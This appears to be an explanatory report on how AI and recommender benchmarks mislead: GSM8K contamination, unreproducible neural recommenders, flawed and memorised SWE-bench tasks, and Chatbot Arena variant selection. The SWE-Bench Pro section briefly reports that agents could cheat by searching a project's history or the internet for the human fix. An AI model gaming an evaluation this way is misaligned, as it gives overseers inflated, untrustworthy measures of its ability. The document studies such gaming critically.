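Researchers at the data company Scale AI re-tested language models on GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems, by commissioning 1,205 new problems meant to be equally hard, called GSM1k (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*). People wrote all the problems without help from a language model. Other people then solved each one without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded it if the two answers differed. The team also matched the number of steps and the size of the answers to those in GSM8K.

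The old and new problems were very difficult to tell apart. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8 percent of the time, against 20 percent by chance. People given 15 minutes solved an average of 4.36 new problems and 4.07 old ones, so the new set may have been slightly easier. Two language models that predated GSM8K, and so could not have trained on it, did about equally well on both sets.

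Some newer models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. With 1,205 problems, a score of 90 percent typically varies by less than a point by chance, so the largest drops were real. Nearly all the models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse, as did several little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard. Models with larger drops also tended to assign a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8K problems, which suggests they had partly memorised those problems. The correlation was moderate, however, so memorisation was probably not the only cause.

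The leading models of the time, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Bean and colleagues suspect contamination has raised GSM8K scores, but the re-test suggests this mattered mainly for weaker models. Zhang and colleagues think the strongest models had learned to reason well enough to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. They point out that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and that the company is unlikely to have kept the problems out of only that model's training data. Even the overfitted models had real ability, since Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

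These results are now dated, since the best models already scored above 95 percent on GSM8K by mid-2024. Artificial Analysis, a testing company, now lists two much harder mathematics tests, MATH-500 and AIME 2025, among the "legacy evaluations" in *Intelligence Benchmarking*, its description of its methods.

### Eighteen neural recommenders

A recommender system learns from records of what people have watched, bought or rated, and gives each user a short list of things they might want. To test one, researchers hide some of each user's past choices from the system and check whether it ranks them highly.

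Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, searched four leading conferences from 2015 to 2018 and found 18 papers that proposed deep learning methods for recommendation. They looked for the code and data, wrote to the authors when these were not public, and waited 30 days for a reply. They could reproduce 7 of the 18.

They then compared these seven methods with much simpler ones, using each original paper's data and procedure. One simple method, nearest neighbours, treats two items as similar if the same people chose them, and recommends items similar to those a user already has. Its settings include how many similar items to consider. The researchers tried 35 combinations of settings for each simple method and kept the best.

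Simple methods often beat six of the seven neural methods. The seventh clearly beat the simplest methods but did not consistently outperform a well-tuned linear model, which adds up weighted evidence from a user's past choices. In *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019) later extended the comparison to 12 reproducible methods and found that simple ones could outperform 11 of them. They concluded that the field had reached "a certain level of stagnation" despite its many papers.

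Collaborative Memory Networks, a 2018 method, shows how this could go unnoticed. Its original paper reported that it beat every competing method on three datasets, but did not compare it with recommending the most popular items to everyone. In the re-test on Epinions, a dataset from a review site, recommending the most popular items put the hidden item in the top five for 54 percent of users, compared with 42 percent for Collaborative Memory Networks. On the other two datasets, tuned versions of older methods did better than it on every measure.

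### Weak baselines

A baseline is an existing method that researchers compare with a new one. It is weak if better methods exist, or if the researchers tuned their own method carefully and left the baseline with poor settings. Weak baselines can spread from paper to paper. Once a neural method has beaten an untuned baseline, later researchers may compare their work only with that neural method, and no one notices that an older method outperforms both.

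Research on document search had the same problem earlier. As Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues recount, Armstrong and colleagues concluded in 2009 that the improvements in a standard search task "don't add up". If ten successive methods each improve on the best existing one by 3 percent, the tenth should be about 34 percent better than the starting point. But if researchers compare all ten with the same weak baseline, the tenth may be only 3 percent better than that baseline, and tuning the baseline might eliminate that gain.

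In *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020), Musgrave, Belongie and Lim reported a similar result for metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together. Papers from the previous four years had often claimed to more than double the accuracy of decade-old methods. When Musgrave and colleagues compared the methods under equal conditions, they found the improvements "marginal at best".

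Benigni, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025) note in *Diffusion Recommender Models and the Illusion of Progress* that standard benchmark problems are more common in document search than in recommendation. Document search researchers still reported progress that was not real, because using a shared dataset does not require them to compare a method with the best previous result. ImageNet's annual competition forced that comparison by ranking all the entries together.

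### Have recommender researchers fixed the problem?

Recent re-tests have found much the same problems. Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025), in *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models*, examined systems that try to infer what a user wants to do, such as buy a gift or browse. They could run the code for 5 of 13 papers from leading conferences and journals, or 38 percent, almost the same rate as in 2019. Each of the five performed worse than at least one traditional method.

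One of the five systems got some of its results from a faulty music dataset, in which some of the answers for 17,290 of 23,566 users had leaked into the training data. After Shehzad and colleagues removed the duplicates and divided the data again, several simple methods did better. The system's designers had also fixed an important setting at the same value for every method they compared and called this fair, although different methods can need different values.

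Some newer recommenders adapt diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. In *Diffusion Recommender Models and the Illusion of Progress*, Benigni and Ferrari Dacrema (2026) tried to reproduce nine such methods from the 2023 and 2024 editions of SIGIR, a leading conference on information retrieval. They could fully reproduce only a quarter of the reported results, and well-tuned simpler methods consistently beat the results in the original papers. In the 2025 version of the study, which covered four of the methods, the performance of some varied by as much as 18 percent between runs. The gains reported for new recommenders are typically a few percent, so a single lucky run could produce a gain of that size.

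The same few researchers carried out many of these re-tests, but others have reached similar conclusions. Benigni and colleagues cite work by Rendle and colleagues, who found that a 2008 method was still competitive when properly tuned, and by Milogradskii and colleagues, who got a 2009 method to match several leading methods of 2024. However, in a 2023 comparison, Anelli and colleagues found that some complex neural methods beat traditional ones on some datasets.

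Recommender-system researchers now share more of their work. Their main conference, RecSys, opened a section for reproducibility papers in 2020, and it grew from 2 papers that year to 22 in 2025. *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (Said and Bellogín, 2026) reviewed 50 of these papers and found better documentation but little change in how researchers test their systems. The papers still relied on a few familiar datasets of film ratings, Amazon purchases and music listening, and 29 of the 50 did not specify how the data was split into training and test sets. Papers that repeated earlier work had become a minority.

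Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Eval4DiRec* that diffusion recommenders still had no common test in September 2026. They offer software that runs 14 of these methods under the same conditions. They are more hopeful than Benigni and Ferrari Dacrema about what diffusion models could do for recommendation, but agree that inconsistent testing makes published results hard to compare. General software of this kind has existed for years, but most published research has not used it.

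### Why the two fields came out differently

ImageNet researchers had little freedom in how they reported results, because the photographs, categories and accuracy measure were fixed and everyone knew the best previous score. Recommender researchers choose their own datasets, measures, data splits and baselines. Benigni and colleagues say the field has no common understanding of which methods are best.

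This freedom can produce apparent gains without cheating. Suppose a new method is exactly as good as its baseline, so it wins on any one dataset half the time. If it must win on three particular datasets, it will succeed by luck one time in eight. If its designers can try six datasets and report the best three, it will succeed about two times in three. This calculation exaggerates the effect by treating the datasets as independent, but choosing among measures and baselines too would increase it.

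In the two-field model, ImageNet was a precise field. Its usual test set had 50,000 photographs, so chance typically moved a score of 80 percent by only about 0.2 points. Even if the standard deviation among competing models' scores were just one point, about 97 percent of the winner's lead would be real, ignoring any effects of reusing the test set. Recommender research looks more like the noisy field, where reported gains are large but shrink when re-tested.

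But the model leaves out untuned baselines, which were probably the larger problem in recommendation. They make every new method look better, and averaging repeated runs does not remove that bias.

Poor measurement may have slowed real progress as well as hidden how slow it was. Researchers who believed the published results spent years refining neural methods that an older technique could beat. But recommendation may also have had less room to improve. Its public datasets are often small. The Netflix Prize offered 100 million film ratings in 2006, but researchers have since gone back to smaller datasets because many neural methods run too slowly on large ones. A purchase log also contains limited information about what someone will buy next, and a simple method might already extract most of it.

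The usual test may even miss some improvements. It scores a system on how well it predicts choices that users have already made, which is only a proxy for suggesting things they would like. Benigni and colleagues note that diffusion models are good at generating many plausible outcomes, whereas the test rewards a single, nearly fixed list. The designers of the methods they studied had restricted this ability, so the models could make little use of it.

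## Programming: how SWE-bench scores rose and lost their meaning

Recommender researchers lacked a common test, but AI developers have had one for programming since 2023. SWE-bench is a test of how well AI models fix real reported bugs, scored with automatic checks that programmers wrote for their own projects. Anyone can run a program and see whether it works, so programming should be easier to measure than recommendation. The best score was 2 percent on the original SWE-bench in 2023 and 95 percent on a later version in June 2026. But by July 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had audited two later versions and withdrawn its support for both.

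### From bug report to hidden tests

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) took its tasks from GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code. Users report bugs there, and programmers propose fixes, which a project's maintainers can merge into its code. The researchers collected about 90,000 proposed changes from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved a reported problem, and that included new or changed tests. A test is a short program that runs part of the code and checks the result. In each of the 2,294 tasks that remained, at least one test failed before the human fix and passed after it.

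OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from SymPy, a library for algebra. A user reported that the function kernS crashed on the expression 2x/(x − 1). The model receives this report and the whole project as it was before the fix. It must find the fault and submit a patch, a list of lines to remove and add. The average project has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code, and the average human fix changes 33 lines.

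A program then applies the patch and runs tests that the model has not seen. For this task, one test calls kernS on the same expression and checks that the answer is right. Other tests check that existing features still work. The model solves the task only if every test passes, and its score is the percentage of tasks it solves.

In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96 percent of SWE-bench's problems. It had to write its patches from files that a simple search program had picked out. Later models usually work inside a scaffold, software that lets them open files, run commands and correct their mistakes. OpenAI noted that GPT-4's score on an easier subset of SWE-bench ranged from 2.7 to 28.3 percent depending on the scaffold.

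### How OpenAI made the Verified subset

OpenAI suspected that many of the original tasks were unfair. In one, a user of the machine learning library scikit-learn reported that a function ignored one of its settings. The hidden test passed only if the function gave a warning with specific wording, which the project's programmers had agreed on later in a discussion the model could not see.

In 2024 OpenAI paid 93 software developers to review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three developers judging each task. It discarded a task if any of the three found a serious problem, which removed 68.3 percent. Reviewers thought the tests might reject valid solutions in 61.1 percent of tasks and found the problem description too vague in 38.3 percent. OpenAI worked with the SWE-bench team to release 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified.

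With the best open scaffold, GPT-4o scored 33.2 percent on the new subset, compared with 16 percent on the full benchmark. The subset contained more easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the original benchmark had understated what models could do.

The new subset was still narrow. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), a review for the research group Epoch AI, found that nearly half the subset's tasks came from one project, the web framework Django. About nine in ten would take an experienced engineer less than an hour, and 87 percent were bug fixes. Much of a programmer's job is designing new features or working out what a vague request means, and the benchmark contains little of either.

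### The February 2026 audit

In the six months to early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent. This could have meant that AI progress in programming was slowing, or that the remaining tasks were faulty. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any flaw they reported.

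They found material flaws in 59.4 percent of the 138 tasks. In 35.5 percent, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct patches that differed from the human fix in some detail. In 18.8 percent, the tests were too wide and covered features missing from the description. The remaining 5.1 percent had other problems.

The narrow tests included one for pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A user wanted its diagrams to show the type of data that each part of a program accepts. The programmer who added this wrote a function called `get_annotation`, which the project's tests load by name. The user's request doesn't mention that name, and a model could solve the problem without such a function, but the tests would then stop with an error before checking any diagrams.

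In one SymPy task with wide tests, the original human fix resolved three bugs. The task description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three, so models often fixed the described bug and still failed.

These percentages apply only to tasks that were difficult for o3. OpenAI found flaws in 82 tasks, or 16.4 percent of the benchmark's 500, and there may be more among those it did not audit. Brand and Denain had estimated a total error rate of only 5 to 10 percent after reading 40 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved. Reviewers evidently disagree about how much a model should be able to infer from a project's conventions.

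### Evidence that models had memorised the fixes

A model trained on the human fix may be able to produce what a faulty test requires. OpenAI first suspected this when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that reviewers had considered almost impossible. For one Django task, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that was missing from the task description. The model's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added this setting around version 4.1, so its training data had apparently included information about later versions of the project.

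OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task over 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce some fixes or task descriptions in detail. Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini gave the correct change and its line numbers when the prompt identified the task only by its ID. GPT-5 had access to the real fixes, so OpenAI used another model to check that it had not revealed too much. The experiment shows that all three models had been trained on some of the tasks, but it can't show how much this raised their scores.

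In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the effect by disguising the code. They renamed files and functions consistently throughout each project, so QuerySet might become LedgerSuite. They also reordered and rewrote the code around the bug and reworded the bug description. The bug and the tests that decided the result stayed the same.

| Model | Original code | Disguised code |
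|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% |

The Gemini model had the largest drop, but Chen and colleagues tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. They also tested each kind of disguise separately on the other three models. New names lowered scores by 6 to 7 points, while a reworded description had almost no effect. The models therefore seem to have relied more on familiarity with the projects than on the wording of the benchmark.

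Unfamiliar names might also make any code harder to follow. To check this, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks created after its release, which it could not have seen in training. The model solved 19 of them (17.3 percent) both with and without the disguise. But a drop in the same proportion as on Verified would have been only four or five tasks, so random variation could have masked it.

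Some of this familiarity is real ability. A programmer who knows Django well will fix bugs in it faster, and so will a model that has read its code many times. That knowledge is much less useful to a company whose code is private.

Researchers also disagree about whether it is a flaw for a bug report to contain its own solution. According to *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), Aleithan and colleagues found that for about a third of the successful patches they checked, the solution was in the report or its comments. Brand and Denain don't consider this a flaw, because people who report bugs often suggest a fix.

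Newer models still reproduce public code. *E2E-SWE* (2026) has models build whole programs from a specification and compares each result with the public original in runs of 12 consecutive code symbols or words. On 30 tasks, more than half of the runs matched for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Eight of the other models did not reach that level on any task.

### How the flaws pushed scores in both directions

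Memorisation raises scores on SWE-bench Verified, and tests that reject correct patches lower them. Together, these effects make it impossible to tell how much of the six-month rise from 74.9 to 80.9 percent was a real improvement in programming ability.

Suppose that the 82 flawed tasks were impossible and the other 418 were sound. The highest possible score would then be 83.6 percent. The leading model would have gone from solving about 90 percent of the sound tasks to about 97 percent, so its failures on them would have fallen by more than two-thirds. Total failures in the published scores fell by only a quarter, so the flawed tasks would have made progress look slower than it was.

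Now suppose that the earlier model had passed none of the flawed tasks and the later model had passed 31 from memory, the number of near-impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved. The later model would then have solved about 89 percent of the sound tasks, which is no improvement. The published scores would be the same in both cases.

Since then, scores have passed the theoretical limit of 83.6 percent. DataNorth's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives Fable 5's score on Verified as 95.0 percent. If that score covers all 500 tasks, Fable 5 passed at least 57 of the 82 flawed ones, even if it solved every sound one. Some of the flawed tasks were only very difficult, and a strong model may be able to guess an unstated name from the surrounding code. But the model could also have remembered the answers, and we can't tell from the score which explanation is right.

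### SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI gave up on Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark from Scale AI designed to avoid the known problems (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025). It has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, and the average human solution changes 107 lines across four files. People added requirements to the tasks, including the names of any functions the tests check for.

To limit contamination, Deng and colleagues took their public tasks from projects with copyleft licences. These licences generally require anyone who distributes a modified version of the code to share it on the same terms, so the team expected companies to avoid training on it. The team also bought 18 private codebases from startups and kept another 858 tasks secret for later checks. In its February audit, OpenAI found some contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, but less than in Verified, and no model could reproduce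 a complete fix word for word.

The best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 percent to 80.3 percent in eight months. A good part of this gain probably came from changes in the test conditions. GPT-5 set the first record at 23.3 percent, but the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* page now lists it at 41.8 percent with a high reasoning setting. Some leaderboard runs had a cost limit and a maximum of 50 turns, while others had no cost limit and up to 250 turns. If looser limits and more reasoning explain GPT-5's second score, they could account for about 18 of the 57 points gained.

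Better models must explain much of the rest. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* reports that by April 2026, Opus 4.7 had scored 64.3 percent, its predecessor 53.4 percent, and Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model 77.8 percent.

OpenAI then audited this benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the public tasks as suspicious. After AI agents examined these in detail, a researcher made the final decisions and judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4 percent of the public set. Human engineers, with five reviewing each task, counted 249, or 34.1 percent. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation.

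Deng and colleagues had tried to prevent many of these problems. The Decoder described a task from the OpenLibrary project in which the instructions called for one space but the hidden test accepted only two. Other flaws made tasks too easy. In 9.4 percent of the public tasks, the main problem human reviewers chose most often was weak tests, which let incomplete fixes pass. A model can therefore score 80.3 percent even though 30 percent of the tasks are broken, but only if it passes at least a third of the broken ones.

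The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the retraction to July 8, 2026, the day before OpenAI released a new model. Anthropic's Fable 5 had the highest score at the time, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to play the benchmark down. The flaws could still be real, but outsiders cannot check because OpenAI has not published its verdicts on individual tasks.

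The 858 secret tasks would be a good re-test because they resemble the public ones but come from different projects. Scale has no plans to publish scores for them on its leaderboards, but it has published early results for the startups' private code. GPT-5 scored 14.9 percent on that code, compared with 23.1 percent on the public set. Memorisation could explain the gap, but the private code may also be harder.

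### Would maintainers accept the patches?

A patch can pass every test and still be hard to read, break something the tests don't cover, or ignore the project's conventions. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported a study of how often this happens. Four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 AI patches for 95 tasks from Verified. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers said whether they would merge each one, without being told whether a person or an AI had written it.

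The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68 percent of them. METR treated this rate as the best anyone could expect and divided the models' acceptance rates by it, so a model with a 34 percent acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50 percent.

After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the automatic tests. About half the AI patches that passed the tests were not good enough to merge. Some had only stylistic problems, but maintainers thought others broke something else or failed to fix the bug. A more lenient standard, which counted any patch at least 80 percent of the way to being mergeable, gave similar results.

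METR also found that the maintainers' scores rose more slowly than the test scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year, but the evidence is weak, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR included only models that were the best available when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn, the maintainers' scores rose faster than the test scores. Maintainers' decisions can also fail to reflect progress. Claude Opus 4 got only a few more patches accepted than its predecessor, but many of its rejected patches fell short only on code quality, where its predecessor's would have failed the tests.

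METR does not conclude that the models could not write acceptable patches. Each had one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments from maintainers and revises the work. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the stylistic problems. The maintainers did not have their usual automatic tools for checking code, and they might have recognised some of the human patches. All the models are now at least a year old.

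METR's study seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit on how often the tests reject valid patches. METR had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and they found a valid patch for only one task. But METR did not choose these patches at random, and OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing. A flawed test also doesn't change the result when the patch is wrong anyway. Unfair tests could therefore matter little for the weaker models METR studied but a lot for models that can solve nearly all the other tasks.

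### Scores from different setups

After withdrawing its recommendation, OpenAI called for new benchmarks written from scratch by experienced developers. DeepSWE is one of these. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) describes it as 113 original tasks with newly written solutions that the projects never merged, so models are less likely to have been trained on them.

Companies soon began to quote DeepSWE scores when they launched models. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) compares four launches from the first days of September 2026. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 67.4 percent, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.7, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 74.1 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 75.4. With 113 tasks, a score in this range typically varies by about 4 points by chance, so the order of the top three means little.

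Marie found that each company had tested its own model and often copied its rivals' scores from leaderboards or other announcements, so the scores did not all come from one experiment. A company can choose the best scaffold and settings for its own model while quoting an older result for a competitor. On another test, AutomationBench, Anthropic reported 26.9 percent for its Opus 5 model and Meta reported 50.3 percent for the same model.

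The choice of scaffold can reverse a ranking. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) ran models from two companies with the same simple scaffold.

| Model | Score reported by its developer | Score with the CAIS scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7% | 50.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4% | 56.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.6% | 51.4% |

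GPT-5.4 scored higher than Opus 4.6 in the companies' own figures but lower in the CAIS test. A common scaffold keeps the conditions the same, but it is not necessarily fairer, since OpenAI's models did better with OpenAI's own coding tool, which is how most customers would use them.

CAIS also found that agents could cheat by searching a project's history or the internet for the human fix. It hid the history and blocked access to GitHub, but warned that the official version of the test might still allow both kinds of search. The number of tasks has also varied. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", notes that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489.

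### The case for audit trails

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every published leaderboard should have an audit trail. It would describe how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, the checks for leaked answers, and the remaining uncertainty. It would also list any requirements that appear only in the tests. If some tasks were cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard would report a separate score for them.

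If OpenAI had published its list of 82 flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified, anyone with a model's results could have calculated a second score on the other 418 and seen whether the leading models were still improving. Memorisation could still have inflated that score, because it can help on sound tasks too.

Companies already disclose some of this. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI noted evidence of memorisation on SWE-Bench Pro when it launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and that Anthropic included a similar footnote when it launched Opus 4.7. Both companies still reported the scores. OpenAI also reported a score of 73.1 percent for GPT-5.5 on an internal benchmark without describing its tasks. Ganhotra wants the same rules to apply to internal benchmarks, which outsiders cannot check.

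The proposed public list of hidden requirements would soon end up in training data, and models could then pass the faulty tests by memorizing the list. Benchmark designers could avoid this by giving the list only to independent auditors, but readers would then have to trust the auditors.

### Software work in 2026

The flaws in SWE-bench help explain why high scores did not always lead to faster work, though they do not mean that AI programming failed to improve. In 2025 METR found that open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, at a time when the best models could solve 40 to 52 percent of Verified tasks.

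By mid-2026 companies were reporting much larger jobs. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that the payments company Stripe had used the model to make a change throughout a codebase of 50 million lines. The work took a day, and Stripe estimated that a team would have needed more than two months to do it by hand. Companies tend to choose their most impressive examples for a launch, and this kind of change may be unusually repetitive, but the job was still far larger than the 33-line fixes in SWE-bench.

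Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports that Fable 5 also did much better than Opus 4.8 on the company's own coding test, solving 65.5 percent of the tasks compared with 45.3 percent. On FrontierCode, which sets difficult tasks and holds the code to professional standards, Fable 5 had the best score of any leading model, but that score was only 29.3 percent, according to The Decoder. Its 80.3 percent on SWE-Bench Pro is therefore a poor guide to how often it can produce professional work on hard problems.

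Automatic tests may have helped models improve even while failing to compare them well. Deng and colleagues note that developers can use tasks like those in SWE-bench for reinforcement learning as well as evaluation. A test that wrongly rejects some good patches still rewards many others that work, so it can remain useful for training long after it stops distinguishing between the best models. But tests rarely reward code for being easy to read and maintain, which may be one reason the maintainers in METR's study rejected so many patches that had passed the tests.

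To look for effects on everyday work, Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Three AI models estimated how long each change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2025, on 2 percent of the days when someone contributed, they produced work that would have taken an estimated 24 hours or more without AI. A year later, the figure was 8 percent. Epoch counted only changes that the project had merged, a stricter standard than passing hidden tests.

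The first figure represents only about two days of work, but the share was even lower in the following quarter, at 0.7 percent of 422 days. The estimates are rough: for a typical change, the highest of the three was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch also treats them as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI, the engineers would have built less or built something different. They work for a leading AI company, so others may have gained less. But nobody can do more than 24 hours of unassisted work in a day, and a constant error in the estimates would not explain why such days became more common.

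## Chatbot Arena: human preference as the measure of success

Programs can't check a wedding speech or advice about a difficult colleague the way they can test a software patch. Many different answers would be good, and people disagree about which is best. To compare chatbots on such requests, developers rely on human judgment, most famously through Arena, a website where visitors choose between answers from two anonymous models. The research organisation LMSYS launched it in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, and it was later called LMArena.

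### How votes become ratings

A visitor types any request and sees answers from two models side by side. The visitor votes for either answer, a tie, or both being bad, and only then learns the models' names. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng et al., 2024) reported on the first 240,000 votes and found that the crowd agreed well with expert raters.

Counting each model's wins would favour those that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from the results of their games. It gives each model a positive strength π and assumes that model A beats model B with probability

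π_A / (π_A + π_B).

A program finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Arena reports them on the scale of Elo chess ratings, where 400 points mean ten times the strength. With ratings R_A and R_B, A's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A model with a 100-point lead should therefore win 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)), or 64 percent, of the non-tied votes. The leading models are much closer. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking from a Chinese technology site, put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first in late November with 1527 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 seventh with 1503. Carbon should beat Fable 5.2 in only about 53 percent of non-tied votes.

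### Llama 4

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download and announced an Arena score of 1417, the second-highest on the site. But Meta credited the score to "an experimental chat version", which was different from the model people could download. The software developer Simon Willison at first missed this detail, then added it to *Initial impressions of Llama 4*.

LMArena published more than 2,000 contests involving the experimental version of Meta's Llama 4. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that this version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena, quoted by Willison (2025), said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference." A Meta spokesperson, quoted by AiNews, described it as a chat-optimised version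 the company had experimented with and "that also performs well on LM Arena."

LMArena ranked the downloadable version around 32nd, behind older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* placed it 15th of 101 models at its release, using an index that combines many benchmarks. The two lists cover different models, so the ranks are not directly comparable, but neither is close to second place.

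### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) accused Arena of giving a few large companies an advantage. It used records of about 2 million contests involving 243 models from 42 developers. In a sample collected between January and March 2025, it identified 27 unreleased variants from Meta and 10 from Google, but none from academic laboratories. A company could test many variants privately and publish only the best score.

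The large companies also received more data. Each contest gives a developer a real user's request. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data, while the 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received 29.7 percent. On some days a single Google or OpenAI model took part in 34 percent of contests, whereas no model from the startup Reka exceeded 3.3 percent. This data helps developers prepare for future contests because different visitors sometimes send the same request. Of the requests from December 2024, 7.3 percent appeared again word for word in January.

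To see how much Arena data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model for the same number of steps, varying only the share of training examples that came from the site. They tested each copy on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena, using an AI judge to compare the copy's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested each copy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

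| Share of training examples from Arena | Wins on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues saw this as a sign of overfitting. The experiment shows that training on Arena data makes a model better at the kind of request people make on Arena, but that improvement could still be useful. A model can get better at answering people's requests without learning more facts, and MMLU wouldn't measure that.

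Most of the team worked for Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared less often than its rivals. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine. It also objected that ArenaHard uses no human votes. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6 percent correlation with Arena's.

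Another disagreement was largely about definitions. LMArena said open models accounted for 40.9 percent of contests, not 8.8 percent. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models, and adding open-weight models brings it to nearly 39 percent.

### Publishing the best of many variants

A developer can raise its rating without improving its model at all. Suppose it submits 27 identical copies under different names, and each receives n votes against evenly matched opponents with known ratings. If there are no ties, chance typically moves a copy's rating by about

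347 / √n points,

which is 11 points after 1,000 votes. The highest of 27 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the best copy's rating will be about 22 points too high. With that much luck, a model that deserved 1503 points in November 2026 would have had 1525 and ranked second instead of seventh.

This is regressional Goodhart, and more votes reduce it. With 3,000 votes for each copy, the expected inflation is 13 points. LMArena similarly estimated about 11 points for the best of 50 variants after 3,000 votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives much larger figures from a simulation, about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena objected that the team had chosen the spread between variants arbitrarily, and the size of the effect depends on that spread.

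Singh and colleagues also tried the method on the real site with two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models scored between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so LMArena was right that chance could explain the difference. But a developer that publishes only the higher score still benefits from it.

New votes on the winning copy would gradually correct its rating. If the site added 2,000 new votes to the first 1,000, the expected inflation would fall from 22 points to about 7. By then, the higher score might already have appeared in a launch announcement.

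Real variants also differ in their true appeal to voters. If that appeal had a standard deviation of 15 points, the highest-scoring of 27 variants would score about 37 points above average after 1,000 votes each, and would keep 24 of those points in a re-test. LMArena considers this a benefit because it thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. But voters may prefer a variant for its tone or formatting, and a re-test with the same kind of voters cannot distinguish that from greater capability.

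### What changed in the rules

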